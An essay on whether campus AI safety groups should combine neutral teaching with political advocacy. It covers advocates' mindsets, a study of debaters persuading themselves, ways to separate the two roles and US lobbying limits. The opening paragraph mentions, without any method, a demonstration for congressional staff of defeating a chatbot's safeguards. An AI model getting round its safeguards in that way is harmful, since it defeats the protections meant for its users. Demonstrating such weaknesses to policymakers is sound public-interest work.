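The group's earlier work in Washington suggests that teaching and public engagement can support each other. According to the organisers, publicity about their demonstration for congressional staff improved the group's credibility on campus and renewed interest in its governance work. But the demonstration showed how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, which people can check for themselves. Endorsing a disputed bill might not have had the same effect.

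### Soldiers and scouts

Campaigning may also change how campaigners think. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that AI advocates have to practise two opposite habits of mind, and that getting good at one tends to erode the other. She compared them to a soldier and a scout, a contrast Julia Galef popularised in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). A soldier defends a position, whereas a scout tries to find out what is true. An advocate who is always a soldier can become "the master of some message" without ever asking whether she believes it, while a scout may be right about AI but have no effect on what happens.

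Her own history fits the warning. While she was campaigning against biased algorithms, her friends' arguments about more capable AI did little to break down what she called her "cognitive walls". She credits her change of mind to using ChatGPT and to stepping back to ask whether she was wrong. But many people who had never campaigned for anything also dismissed the risk before ChatGPT, so advocacy may not have been what held her back.

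Better evidence comes from an experiment at international debating competitions, where organisers assign debaters to a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards the side they had to defend, and that they became more confident in that side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

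These were experienced debaters who knew their sides had been assigned at random. A student who picks a bill because she likes it and spends a semester defending it has more reason to believe her own arguments. If she also leads a discussion on that bill, she may think she is presenting both sides while making one of them sound weak. The experiment measured beliefs around a single debate, so it can't show how long such effects last or how they affect teaching.

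Revanur's remedy is to pause regularly, keep learning, and spend time with people who value "unmotivated disagreement". She recommends talking to AI safety researchers, who question even offhand remarks. This would catch many errors, but most of those researchers share her concern about catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would test different assumptions. In a student group, facilitators could also take turns arguing for the side they like least, though the debating experiment suggests that this might temporarily bias them toward that side.

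### Workable arrangements

| Arrangement | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate organisations | Clear purposes, accounts and leaders | Two sets of organisers and paperwork |
| Separate tracks in one group | A course without a party line | Outsiders still see one name |
| Members campaign as individuals | The group's neutrality and everyone's freedom to speak | The campaign can't use the group's name |
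| Stated positions with opposing speakers | Honesty about what organisers believe | Some students stay away, and good opponents are hard to find |

Larger organisations often split teaching and campaigning between separate groups. Some charities work alongside a social welfare organisation that can lobby without limit, as The Conversation explains. The names can indicate the division of work, as with the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047.

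Splitting one charity into two doesn't get around the lobbying limits, however. If one controls the other's decisions on legislation, or has enough people on the other's board to determine those decisions, the IRS treats the two as a single organisation. Two such charities with $1 million of qualifying expenditure each would share a lobbying limit of $250,000, the same as one charity with $2 million. If they were independent, each could spend $175,000, or $350,000 together.

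Running separate organisations for teaching and campaigning is too much work for most campus groups. George Washington University's organisers already spent roughly 40 hours a week on one organisation. Members who want to campaign can instead join an existing campaign group, such as the Young People's Alliance, which has campus chapters. The campus group then loses some of its most energetic people on busy evenings, but it doesn't have to build its own campaign.

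Separate tracks within one group need less administration. One team teaches and takes no position, while another writes letters and meets legislators. This can work if different people lead the two teams and the advocacy team doesn't recruit during the course. In a group with six organisers, though, the same person will probably do both. A newspaper that reports the group's support for a bill also won't mention that the reading cohort was neutral.

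A group can let its members campaign as individuals with almost no downside. A student can sign a letter in her own name, as Bores did in September 2026, without involving the group. The separation is less convincing when all the officers sign with their titles or use the group's mailing list to collect signatures.

Stating a position and inviting opponents is the most intellectually demanding option. One evening with a critic isn't enough to balance eight weeks with people who share the group's position, so the opponents' best work also has to be in the weekly readings. The critic should also be someone who would persuade some of the audience. George Washington University's evening with Will Rinehart was a good start because it left more time for questions than for the lecture.

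Combining the last two approaches would probably work best for most campus groups. The group wouldn't endorse bills, but its members could campaign in their own names, and its organisers would tell applicants what they believe and who funds the group. The group would lose little influence, since a student club's name on a letter rarely changes a vote.

School workshops run by Encode, an advocacy organisation, reached far more students than any campus course, and a campaigner who has negotiated a law can explain the process better than most teachers. But pupils taught by a campaigner may hear only one side. A school that invites one should tell pupils which laws the speaker is campaigning for, and find time in another lesson for someone who opposes those laws.
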